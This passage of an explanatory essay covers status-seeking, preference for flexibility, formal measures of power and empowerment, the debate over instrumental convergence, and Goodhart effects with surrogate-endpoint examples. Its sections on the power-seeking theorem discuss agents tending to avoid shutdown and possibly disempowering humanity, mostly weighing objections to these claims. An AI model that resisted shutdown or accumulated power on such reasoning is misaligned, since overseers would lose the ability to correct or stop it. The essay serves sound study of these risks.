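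In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes proposes an innate drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, which correspond closely to prestige and dominance. People then learn what produces these feelings in their particular society, which would explain why the signs of status vary so much. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* supports part of this account, arguing that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history. A commenter on Byrnes's *Social drives 2* objects that approval can keep a custom going but can't easily start one. Byrnes answers that social patterns may first arise from nonsocial causes.

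Other replies question whether there is anything to explain. If a man spends the evening with friends, an observer can say that he is raising his standing among them, and if he stays at work, that he wants a promotion. Because status-seeking fits both choices, it doesn't explain why he made one rather than the other. A defender of the concept answered that it still rules out most of what the man could do, since few actions raise anyone's status. Another commenter suggested that status-seeking suits schools, armies and firms because people designed them to make use of it. Tyre himself worries that he may be fitting his explanation to behavior he has already observed. A reader replied with possible cases of misdirected status-seeking, such as arguing on internet forums and playing the hero in a computer game.

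Tyre and Byrnes agree that learning explains much of why people pursue status, and they expect similar behaviour in most situations. Their predictions differ when being liked and being ahead do not go together. The card game could test this with two versions, one in which the group applauds only the winner and one in which it applauds everyone who sends at least 18 cards. Applause that anyone can earn makes people feel liked without putting them ahead of the others. The result would favour Byrnes if this applause led people to send as many extra cards as applause for the winner alone, and Tyre if it led them to send hardly any extra. It would be less decisive if feeling admired already involves a comparison with others.

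Brain recordings might also help distinguish Tyre's view from Byrnes's. Tyre's would gain support if the same pattern of activity appeared whenever people planned for status, whether the sign of status was a seat at lunch or a film career, and if disrupting that pattern weakened all such plans. Byrnes's would gain support if the plans shared only the activity of the innate system that marks them as desirable.

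People may also seek status because it gives them influence over what happens next, an idea that a commenter on Tyre's essay credits to the writer Jacob Cannell. If so, people could learn to want status without any innate social drive, much as the fathers in the marriage model learned to want rank. People who grew up where rank brought no influence should then have little interest in it. The students who paid for useless applause don't refute this, because they grew up where recognition is often useful.

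## Is it worth having more options or power whatever one wants?

Influence is useful for many purposes, so it may be worth having even to someone who doesn't yet know what they will want. The same goes for savings, free time and a broad education. If some positions are good for almost any aim, a bounded agent can store a value for them and work towards them before it has decided on its aims. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to make this idea precise, and they disagree about how much follows from it.

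### Keeping options open

The economist Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and one item from it later. In his theory a menu is always at least as good as any part of it, and two menus combined can be better than either alone. Kreps showed that a person with such preferences chooses as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. If *t* is a taste they might turn out to have, a menu M is worth

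V(M) = Σ P(t) · max u(x, t), where x is anything on the menu

Ahn and Sarver (2013) give the example of a diner who doesn't know whether they will want steak or salad. Suppose the utilities are these:

| | Steak mood (probability 0.6) | Salad mood (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | 10 | 4 |
| Salad | 3 | 8 |

A restaurant that serves only steak is worth 7.6, one that serves only salad is worth 5, and one that serves both is worth 9.2. A diner who already knew they would want steak would get 10 from the steak restaurant and no more from the one that serves both.

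We can't tell from the 9.2 how likely the diner thinks each mood is. Someone who thought the moods equally likely, but felt more strongly about food when in the mood for steak, could value every menu exactly as the diner does. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, addresses this by letting the choice of menu depend on events that an observer can also see. Ahn and Sarver compare the choice of menu with what the person later picks from it, which can also show that the person overlooked a taste they turned out to have.

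Each new option usually adds less than the one before. Suppose that each option's worth is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* options are worth less than *x* is xⁿ, so the best is worth n/(n + 1) on average. That average is 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. The third option adds 1/12, while the tenth adds only 1/110.

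Extra options add no value if they are always worth the same as the ones an agent already has. A choice of ten identical flats is worth no more to a tenant than an offer of one, no matter how uncertain the tenant's tastes are.

A choice from one menu can also determine the next menu, as when a person's spending this year determines what they can choose from next year. In a Duke University working paper, Krishna and Sadowski extend Kreps's idea to such cases with a form of the Bellman equation.

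### Two measures of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives each state its reward, and they average over many such functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

V*_R(s) is the value of state *s* to an agent with reward function R that chooses perfectly from then on, and E is the average over the reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't change. The factor in front turns the discounted total into a kind of average reward per step. Without it, the total would generally grow without limit as γ approached 1.

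If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. If the agent must instead return immediately after each visit to the second state, the first state's POWER is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

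Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure without goals or rewards in 2005. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what it later observes. As *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains, in the original version the agent settles on a sequence of *n* actions in advance, and the measure looks only at the state Sₙ where it ends up:

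Empowerment(s) = max I(A; Sₙ)

I(A; Sₙ) is the average number of bits someone would learn about the actions from seeing only the end state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions at random. The agent need not act in that way because, according to *Empowerment* (2013), the measure concerns only how the agent could affect the world.

Empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same state (*Efficient Empowerment*, 2015). When the agent's actions fully determine the result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes it can reach (*Prediction and Empowerment*, 2026), so eight outcomes give three bits. Chance lowers empowerment. For example, a two-way switch that does the opposite of what the agent wants one time in ten gives about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

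| Outcomes the agent can choose between | POWER with random rewards | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.6 |

An agent with a hundred outcomes to choose from can already satisfy almost any randomly chosen goal, so further outcomes hardly raise its POWER. Its empowerment keeps rising, even if the new outcomes matter little to anyone. But POWER depends on which goals are averaged, so if the agent wants to be shut down under every goal, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

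Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense, since an effect it never observes adds nothing to its empowerment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" defines which parts of the future the agent seeks to control. The formula contains no goals, but whoever chooses the sensor still decides what matters to the agent.

The original version of empowerment can also miss control that depends on reacting to events. Suppose two keys swap places at random each morning, and a note shows which one opens the door. Someone who must choose the left or right key the night before cannot influence whether the door opens, while someone who reads the note first controls it completely. *Goal Revelation* uses a version in which the agent observes the state as it acts, which would count this control as one bit. POWER also counts it, because the policies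 in its definition respond to the current state.

### What the theorem proves

An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to room *x*, where it has to stay. The right door leads to room *y*, where it can stay or move on to room *z* and stay there. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the rooms. If the agent's discount factor γ is above 0.5, the right door is better in four of them, and the left door is better only in the two where *x* has the reward of 3. If γ is below 0.5, each door is better in three, because the agent discounts future rewards too heavily for a good room *z* to make up for first passing through a poor room *y*.

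By this count, rewards favour the right door at least as often as the left at any γ. If a set of rewards makes the left door better, swapping the rewards of *x* and *y* makes room *y* as good as *x* was, so the agent does better by going right and staying there. Each set of rewards that favours the left door therefore has a counterpart that favours the right one.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. They represent a possible future as a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. One set of futures contains a copy of a second set if swapping some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. In our example, swapping *x* with *y* turns "stay in *x*" into "stay in *y*", which is one of the futures behind the right door.

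If state A's possible futures include a copy of state B's, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards give A more POWER than B as give B more than A. The theorem about actions also requires that the agent have no other way of reaching the states that each of the two actions leads to (Thorstad 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*). Under that condition, at least as many rearrangements favour the action with the larger set of futures as favour the other action. Both results hold for every discount factor below 1.

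Computer scientists often model shutdown as a state that a machine can't leave. A machine that keeps running usually has many possible futures, so it will tend, in the theorem's sense, to do better by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

### When options hurt

An agent that chooses perfectly and without effort can ignore the options it doesn't want, but a bounded agent has to spend time finding the best one. Suppose examining each option in the example with random worths lowers the agent's utility by 0.02. Six options are then worth 6/7 − 0.12, or about 0.74, and a seventh would add slightly less than the 0.02 lost by examining it. If the agent has to examine all of them, twenty are worth only 0.55. The philosopher Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*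 that wanting a curated list isn't irrational. Extra options can also harm agents who can't trust their later choices, like a drinker who wants only one drink but will order a second if the bar serves it.

Giving up an option can change what a rival does. Suppose a café owner earns 10 while no one else trades on the street. If a rival opens, the owner can share the customers, which brings the owner 5 and the rival 3, or start a price war, which brings the owner 2 and costs the rival 2. Because 5 is more than 2, the rival expects the owner to share, and so opens. If the owner had publicly signed a contract to undercut any newcomer, the rival would stay away and the owner would keep the 10. Losing the option to share is therefore worth 5 to the owner, provided the rival knows about it.

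Having more options than other people may also provoke their resentment and competition, as Gallow notes. Suppose a new source of influence is worth 2 to its owner if nobody reacts, but there is a 40 percent chance that rivals will respond in a way that reduces that value by 6. On average, the owner is 0.4 worse off for having it.

None of these cases contradicts the theorem. The café owner who can still share has more moves after a rival opens, but can no longer bring about a street without a rival. The futures open to this owner therefore don't include all those open to an owner with a contract. Applying the theorem requires counting the results an agent can bring about once others have reacted, which is much harder than counting its moves.

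### From useful to worth pursuing

Many people who worry about advanced AI argue that power is useful for nearly all goals, so a capable system will probably pursue it whatever its goals are. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and its best-known statement is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Gallow argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. In discussion, some people have replied that a superintelligence would face much smaller drawbacks in acquiring wealth and technology. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires.

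He then asks what we should expect of a rational agent if we know nothing about its desires. He assigns each possible outcome a random value, independent of the others and with the same average. In a single decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three or more acts, however, it is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. For example, suppose that the random values follow the same bell curve, that two acts each have one certain outcome, and that a third has four other equally likely outcomes. The agent will choose the third act about 28 percent of the time and each of the others about 36 percent of the time. It chooses the third less often because the best of several acts usually has an extreme value, and an average of four values is less often extreme than a single value.

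Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. This is consistent with the equal odds for any two acts. Suppose that ten complete plans are equally likely to be best, and that nine of them begin with buying a set of tools. There is then a 90% chance that the best plan begins with buying the tools.

Gallow doesn't think this amounts to a bias towards power in any ordinary sense. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might even close off options, since an agent would then have fewer others to interact with. An agent that improved its own mind might also find its later choices harder to predict, and so leave more to chance.

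In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim. He describes a situation by its set of available lotteries, where each lottery is the set of probabilities of final outcomes that the agent could bring about by acting in a particular way. He gives the agent random goals with no bias towards any outcome, but unlike Gallow, he doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is strictly more likely to choose the first. If the first situation extends the other's set of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

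Suppose there are three possible outcomes. An agent with few resources can give whichever outcome it likes best a probability of 0.5, and the other two 0.25 each. With more resources, it can raise the 0.5 to 0.6, leaving the others 0.2 each. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes prefers to have more resources, and will accept some risk to get them. If its favourite outcome is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing, it will accept up to a one in six chance of ending up with nothing, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5.

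Survival fits this account fairly well, because a dead agent has only one lottery over outcomes left, and a living agent could usually get much the same one by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore it.

Gallow warned that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends with no downside, it is of course useful, but so are birthday candles with no downside. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary, but replies that they also show when an agent would take a risk to gain power, and that they support more specific claims about survival and information.

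The more serious limit is that few real choices fit the definitions. Most actions open some possibilities and close others, as when a student chooses between medicine and law. Tarsney tries a looser definition, on which one situation confers more power than another if its lotteries include a relabelled copy of the other's, plus additional ones. An agent is then at least as likely to choose the situation with more power, but not always more likely. In his example, there are three outcomes, and the third always has a probability of 1/6. The first path gives the first outcome a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/3. The second path lets the agent choose between 1/3 and 1/2 or 1/6 and 2/3 for those outcomes. Agents that prefer the first outcome to the second take the first path, and those that prefer the second outcome take the second path. The extra lottery, 1/6 and 2/3, helps only agents that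 would have taken the second path without it, so the two paths remain equally likely to be chosen.

Tarsney proves that no concept of power that predicts choices in this way can rank every pair of situations. He expects the idea to predict more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it wanted would do about as well as possible by its own standards, so most trade-offs would disappear.

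### How much power, and for which agents?

Even if an agent wants some power, it may not want much. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page accompanying a book on the dangers of superintelligence, compares convergent goals to refuelling, because nearly all drivers have to stop for petrol wherever they are going. But drivers normally stop buying petrol when the tank is full. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that AI systems want power enough to disempower humanity to get it.

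Thorstad also questions what follows from counting rearranged rewards. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the theorem at least as many rearrangements favour entering it as favour staying out. Either designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or agents will treat its states as much the same and we learn little from the count.

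The second answer is surely right. If a hundred sheep-counting states have independent random rewards, the best is worth 0.99 on average, but if they all share one reward, it is worth 0.5, the same as a single state. This reply doesn't refute every argument for avoiding shutdown, because a running machine's possible futures may differ in ways that matter to it. But anyone making that argument has to show that they do, which they can't do by counting states.

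Thorstad's other objection concerns agents whose goals we know something about. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the rearrangements of these numbers make one of the crimes the best choice, but he doesn't have his actual values by luck. He argues that, likewise, an AI system that can learn values and has had reasonable, if imperfect, training couldn't easily have ended up with any rearrangement of its goals.

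How far this helps depends on how well training works. In the two-door example, if training makes a patient agent want room *x* 80 percent of the time and otherwise gives it random goals, the agent goes left about 87 percent of the time, although two thirds of the rearrangements favour going right. It goes right the other 13 percent of the time, and whether that risk is acceptable depends on what it would do there. Tarsney assumes ignorance about an agent's goals to find its default tendencies, and thinks it is unclear whether training can reliably remove the undesirable ones.

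## When does a proxy mislead the agent who relies on it?

Wealth, rank and open options are all proxies for the outcomes that an agent ultimately cares about. A proxy can predict well for years and then fail as soon as someone acts on it. The economist Charles Goodhart noted in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control, and writers now call such failures Goodhart effects. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds: the proxy may contain noise, pursuing it may lead the agent into unfamiliar conditions, an intervention may break its link with the goal, or other people with their own aims may exploit it.

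### Another path to the outcome

Suppose that the difficult project, which raises the chance of promotion from 0.3 to 0.5, also means years of overwork that damage the person's health. Life with the promotion is then worth 4.2 instead of 6.2, and life without it 2.6 instead of 3.6. A person who relies on the stored values would still estimate the project's expected utility at 4.90. The true figure is 0.5 × 4.2 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 3.40, less than the 4.38 the person could expect without the project.

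The stored values may be quite accurate for colleagues who won promotion in the ordinary way. They fail here because the project also affects the person's health, so the promotion no longer captures the project's full effect on their life. A chess program makes a similar mistake when it gives up pawns to push a loss past its search horizon, since the sacrifice improves the score at the end of the search without preventing the loss.

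Medical researchers face this problem whenever they judge a treatment by an early sign, such as the size of a tumour, because waiting for deaths would take too long. They call the early sign a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main condition is

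λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

where λ is the death rate at time *t*, S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and *x* is the treatment. Once researchers know how the surrogate has developed, knowing the treatment must tell them nothing more about the risk of death. The surrogate must also predict the death rate, or a treatment could change the surrogate without changing anything that matters. Even then, the definition promises only a valid test of whether there is an effect, and leaves its size open.

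Whether a surrogate meets the condition depends on which treatments the researchers are comparing. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, the chance of promotion may be a good guide for choosing between two evening courses, but a bad one for choosing between a course and overwork.

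A surrogate that meets the condition can be hard to define. Prentice discusses researchers who wanted to compare breast cancer screening programmes by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths. Their definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out hardly ever kill, but also narrow enough that, among women with advanced cancer, screened and unscreened women die at the same rate.

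He was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea, and cited a large trial that lowered people's blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected fall in heart disease deaths. One reason he gave is that lowering risk may take years to help and may never make up for the earlier years of high risk. Two people with the same blood pressure today can therefore have different prospects if one of them had high blood pressure for years. The same is true of two people with the same wealth if one of them spent thirty years in poverty.

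### Drugs that improved the sign and killed the patient

Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce irregular extra beats, and some drugs suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them saves lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then compared drug and placebo only among the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. They therefore already knew that the drugs improved the surrogate, the frequency of extra beats, in these patients.

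After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, and attributes two thirds of the deaths to arrhythmia, the danger the drugs were supposed to reduce.

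Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse (*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*). *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggests asking to judge the danger: whether the treatment might do harm by a path that bypasses the surrogate, whether something else might cause both the good surrogate and the good outcome, and whether the treatment might improve the surrogate in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it.

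Overwork does harm that bypasses the surrogate. In such cases, a stronger treatment may not help. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that if a drug's lethal side effects grow in proportion to its benefit through the surrogate, patients may not live any longer, however much the surrogate improves.

A common cause can mislead an agent even when the action has no side effects. In the original example, promoted people's lives are worth 2.6 more than other people's. Suppose that 1.0 of this comes from good health, because healthy people win promotion more often, and only 1.6 from the promotion itself. The project then adds 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 instead of 0.52. Screening off fails here too, though less obviously. Someone who won promotion only because of the project is probably less healthy than a colleague who won it without the project, so knowing whether a promoted person did the project still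 helps to predict how that person's life will go.

VanderWeele's question about different people is the easiest to overlook. Suppose half of a firm's staff would gain 4 from a promotion and the other half, who hate managing people, would lose 1. The average gain is 1.5. A training course raises the chance of promotion by 0.2, but only for those who hate managing. The firm sees the average chance rise by 0.1 and predicts an average gain of 0.15, but the staff lose 0.1 on average.

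The obvious remedy is to watch the other path as well. If the person values each combination of promotion and health separately, and overwork ruins their health with probability *h* whether or not they win the promotion, the project is worth

4.90 − 1.5*h*

It is worth taking on if *h* is below about 35 percent. The person now needs four stored values instead of two, and has to know to watch their health.

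### Combining several early measures

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, turn this remedy into a general method. They start with older data that record both a set of early measures S and the long-run outcome Y. From these they estimate the average outcome for each combination of early measures, h(s) = E[Y | S = s]. They then calculate this figure for every person in a new trial and compare the averages:

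Effect = E[h(S) | treated] − E[h(S) | untreated]

The function *h*, the surrogate index, is a value function for people's situations, learned from the lives of others. Making a prediction for each person before averaging can matter a great deal. In the example with the √c utility, suppose everyone has £25,000 and one year to live, and a scheme replaces the money with an even chance of £60,000 or nothing. Average wealth rises to £30,000, but average utility falls from 5 to about 3.9.

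The method requires that once all the early measures are known, knowing the treatment does not help predict the later outcome. Several measures are more likely to meet this requirement than one. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online advertisement. People who click on an informative advertisement often buy the product, so clicks predict sales. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks without making anyone want the product. A firm that also counts the time people spend on its website is less likely to overestimate the sales that clickbait will bring. The method also requires people with the same early measures to have the same prospects in the older data as in the new.

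Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside county, 4,405 people joined at random and 1,040 did not, and researchers followed them for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. To see whether they could have predicted this early, Athey and colleagues built an index from 13,725 people in three other places and applied it to the first months in Riverside:

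| Quarters of data | Effect on employment so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Someone who assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated the benefit by more than 80 percent after a year and a half. The index came close because not everyone in the other places who found work early kept it. It was also more precise, with a standard error half that of the nine-year result.

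Part of this success could be luck. With six quarters of data, Athey and colleagues found no clear sign that the programme affected later employment except through the early measures. But people in Riverside did slightly worse in the long run than people elsewhere with the same early measures, so the two groups weren't fully comparable. This difference cancels out when researchers compare treated with untreated people if it is constant, but not if it varies with the early measures. Without the assumption that the early measures screened off the programme from later employment, the same data would allow any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points.

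Results from other fields are mixed but mostly encouraging. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied the index to nine long trials of programmes in poorer countries, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. It understated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and its standard errors were about half those of the trials' long-run results. They suspect that it missed some of the ways the programmes worked. A better fit to the older data didn't reduce the error, so an agent can't tell from the fit alone whether its proxies are safe.

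Technology firms face the same problem in their experiments on users. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that practitioners often use the simplest surrogate, the early effect on the measure they care about, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested an index built from such early readings on 200 experiments at Netflix. Its conclusions after 14 days agreed with direct measurements after 63 days about 95 percent of the time, but it identified at most 79 percent of the changes that the later measurements showed to be worth launching. Overall agreement can be high despite such misses when many experiments have no clear effect.

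The index can also be too high. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes older data in which people received further investments after the first one. An index based on such data includes the benefits of those later investments in the value of early success. Similarly, if promoted colleagues also received years of training and mentoring, a person who judges the value of promotion by those colleagues' careers will overrate a promotion that comes without such help.

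### The best-looking option

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can mislead an agent even if its estimates are right on average and its actions have no side effects. That option tends to look best partly because it is good and partly because the agent has overrated it. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse.

Suppose a person is choosing among ten jobs. The jobs' true worth to the person follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the person's estimate of each job adds an independent error with the same distribution. On average, the job with the highest estimate will appear to be worth 2.18 but will really be worth 1.09. With a hundred jobs, the figures are about 3.55 and 1.77, so the person gets a better job but overestimates its worth by more.

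The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average. If *v* is the variance of true worth, *n* the variance of the error and *x* the estimate, then with an average worth of 0

E[worth | x] = x · v / (v + n)

Here *v* and *n* are equal, so the person should halve every estimate. This makes the forecast for the best-looking job right on average. It doesn't change the choice, because the estimates stay in the same order.

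Shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the person has worked for one employer for years and rates a job there at 1.5, with an error variance of 0.25. They rate a job at an unfamiliar firm at 2.5, with an error variance of 4. The corrected values are 1.2 and 0.5, so the familiar employer is the better choice. In the extreme case, the value of one option is known exactly. Someone who knows their current job is worth 1.5 should not leave it for the best-looking of the ten, which appears to be worth 2.18. Shrinkage can also change the order of options when the person has different expectations about the groups they come from.

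Manheim and Garrabrant say that an inexact measure cannot avoid this kind of Goodhart effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, because an agent can correct for it with Bayes's rule, which is what shrinkage does. Both are right, because shrinkage can correct the person's forecast of 2.18 but cannot raise the 1.09 they actually get. Someone who knew the true worth of all ten jobs would get 1.54, and only better information can close that gap. The correction also requires knowing roughly how noisy the estimates are, so people who overrate their own judgement will shrink their estimates too little.

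*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) concludes that even weak attempts to optimise a measure make the agent more likely to miss its real target. The example doesn't support this. Picking a job at random would yield 0 on average, while choosing by the noisy estimate yields 1.09, so the person is disappointed but still better off for using the estimate.

The same bias affects programs that learn stored values from experience. Q-learning, a common method in reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, it moves that estimate towards

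r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where *r* is the reward it received and s′ is the state it reached. The maximum picks out overestimates. If ten actions in the next state are all truly worth 0, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate will be 1.54 on average. The program passes this imaginary value back to the earlier state, and from there to states before it.

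These errors distort the program's choices because it overrates states more when they offer more actions or when it has tried those actions less. Such a learner will therefore tend to overvalue having options open, even if the options are all equally mediocre.

One fix is to keep two independent sets of estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. The errors in the second set are independent of those that made the action look good in the first, so the average in the example is 0, the correct value. But this method can underestimate the value. Suppose the two actions are truly worth 1 and 0, with errors as before. The state is then worth 1 to an agent that always picks the better action, but the ordinary method's estimate averages 1.20 and the two-set method's averages 0.76.

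### Beyond the range of experience

The corrections so far depend on the proxy's errors behaving as they did in the past. An agent that pushes the proxy beyond its past range may no longer be in the conditions where it learned what the proxy was worth. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, and they distinguish cases where the agent's rule for valuing the proxy was always too simple from cases where the world changes at some threshold.

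Suppose a violinist adds *h* hours of practice a week, and the true benefit, after allowing for fatigue, is h − 0.05h². She has tried between zero and four extra hours. A rule of 0.8 per hour leaves out the squared term, but over that range it is never wrong by more than 0.2, which is too small an error for her to notice. The true benefit is greatest at 10 hours, where it is 5. At 20 hours the rule predicts 16, but the true benefit is 0, and beyond that she is worse off than with no extra practice.

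She can protect herself by adding an hour or two at a time and checking how much each increase helps. The benefits will shrink as she approaches 10 hours, and she will stop near there. The person who kept working for money that no longer improved their life needed a similar check.

Small steps help less when the relation between the proxy and the goal changes suddenly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that measures wind speed correctly up to the limit of its design and reads too low beyond it. A reading at the limit could then mean far more damage than a rule fitted to ordinary winds would predict, however carefully it was fitted. *Embedded Agency* observes that such changes often come with little or no warning. A trained program that has learned to pursue a proxy for its goal has the same problem when it meets a situation where pursuing the proxy no longer serves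 the goal.

An agent can guard against a sudden change by knowing why the proxy works. Someone who knows how the instrument works can look up its limit in the manual and distrust any reading near it. An agent without this knowledge can only stay near familiar conditions and accept that it will miss some good options outside them.

### When is it safe to push hard?

If a proxy is never wrong by more than ε, an agent that maximises it loses at most 2ε in a single choice, however many options it searches. The same bound applies to a chess program's evaluation function. It is useful where errors have a natural limit, but in most real problems nobody can name an ε that holds for every option.

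If errors have no limit, the result of maximizing the measure depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* by studying how the correlation between the goal and the measure changes as an agent raises the measure. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which raising the measure further becomes useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when errors have a long tail, meaning that huge values are rare but not negligible.

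The ten jobs illustrate the difference. The table gives the average true worth of an option with a given score. True worth follows a bell curve in both columns. The errors follow the same bell curve in one column and, in the other, a Cauchy distribution, which has very long tails.

| Score | True worth, bell-curve errors | True worth, long-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
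| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

When a proxy's errors follow a bell curve, a higher score always means a better option on average, but when the errors are long-tailed, this holds only up to a score of about 2.5. A score of 10 would require either an almost impossibly good option or a large error, and large errors are much more common, so the option is probably ordinary. An agent that accepts the first option to score about 2.5 therefore does better than one that searches for the highest score.

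An agent that knows how its errors are distributed can use the same calculation to convert each score into an expected worth, and maximise that instead. An agent that has seen only a few dozen errors will find it hard to estimate how likely large ones are, because it may not have seen one yet.

In this example, picking an option with an extreme score yields only an average one, which wastes effort but is no disaster. The result can be worse when errors are related to an option's true worth, as when the investments that promise the most are frauds. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) therefore analyses the problem without assuming that errors are independent of worth.

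A proxy can also be ruinous because it leaves something out. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that leaving some human preferences out of an AI system's goal can be catastrophic when the system makes the fullest use of resources. To illustrate why resources matter, we can consider a person who divides 10 units of time and energy between work *w* and health *k*. Their utility is ln *w* + ln *k*, but the proxy counts only work.

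Utility is 2.77 with 2 units of work and 8 of health. Shifting from health towards work raises it to a maximum of 3.22, at 5 units of each. Utility then falls to 2.20 with 9 units of work, about zero with 9.9 and −2.30 with 9.99, and it continues to fall without limit as health approaches zero. The proxy rises throughout, and in the early stages the person can truthfully report that following it has made their life better.

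Putting everything into work is ruinous only if health is indispensable. If utility were √w + √k, doing so would give 3.16, against a maximum of 4.47 and a starting value of 4.24, so the person's loss would be limited. An agent that can't measure everything it cares about can therefore protect itself by setting a minimum for the few things it can't do without. With at least 2 units reserved for health, the worst result in the first example is 2.77, no lower than the starting point.

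### When other people respond

A proxy can also mislead when someone's income or position depends on it, because that person has a reason to manipulate it. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* retells how the French authorities in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails to get rid of rats. Catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Before the bounty, a severed tail was excellent evidence of a dead rat, because no one had a reason to cut one off and let the rat go.

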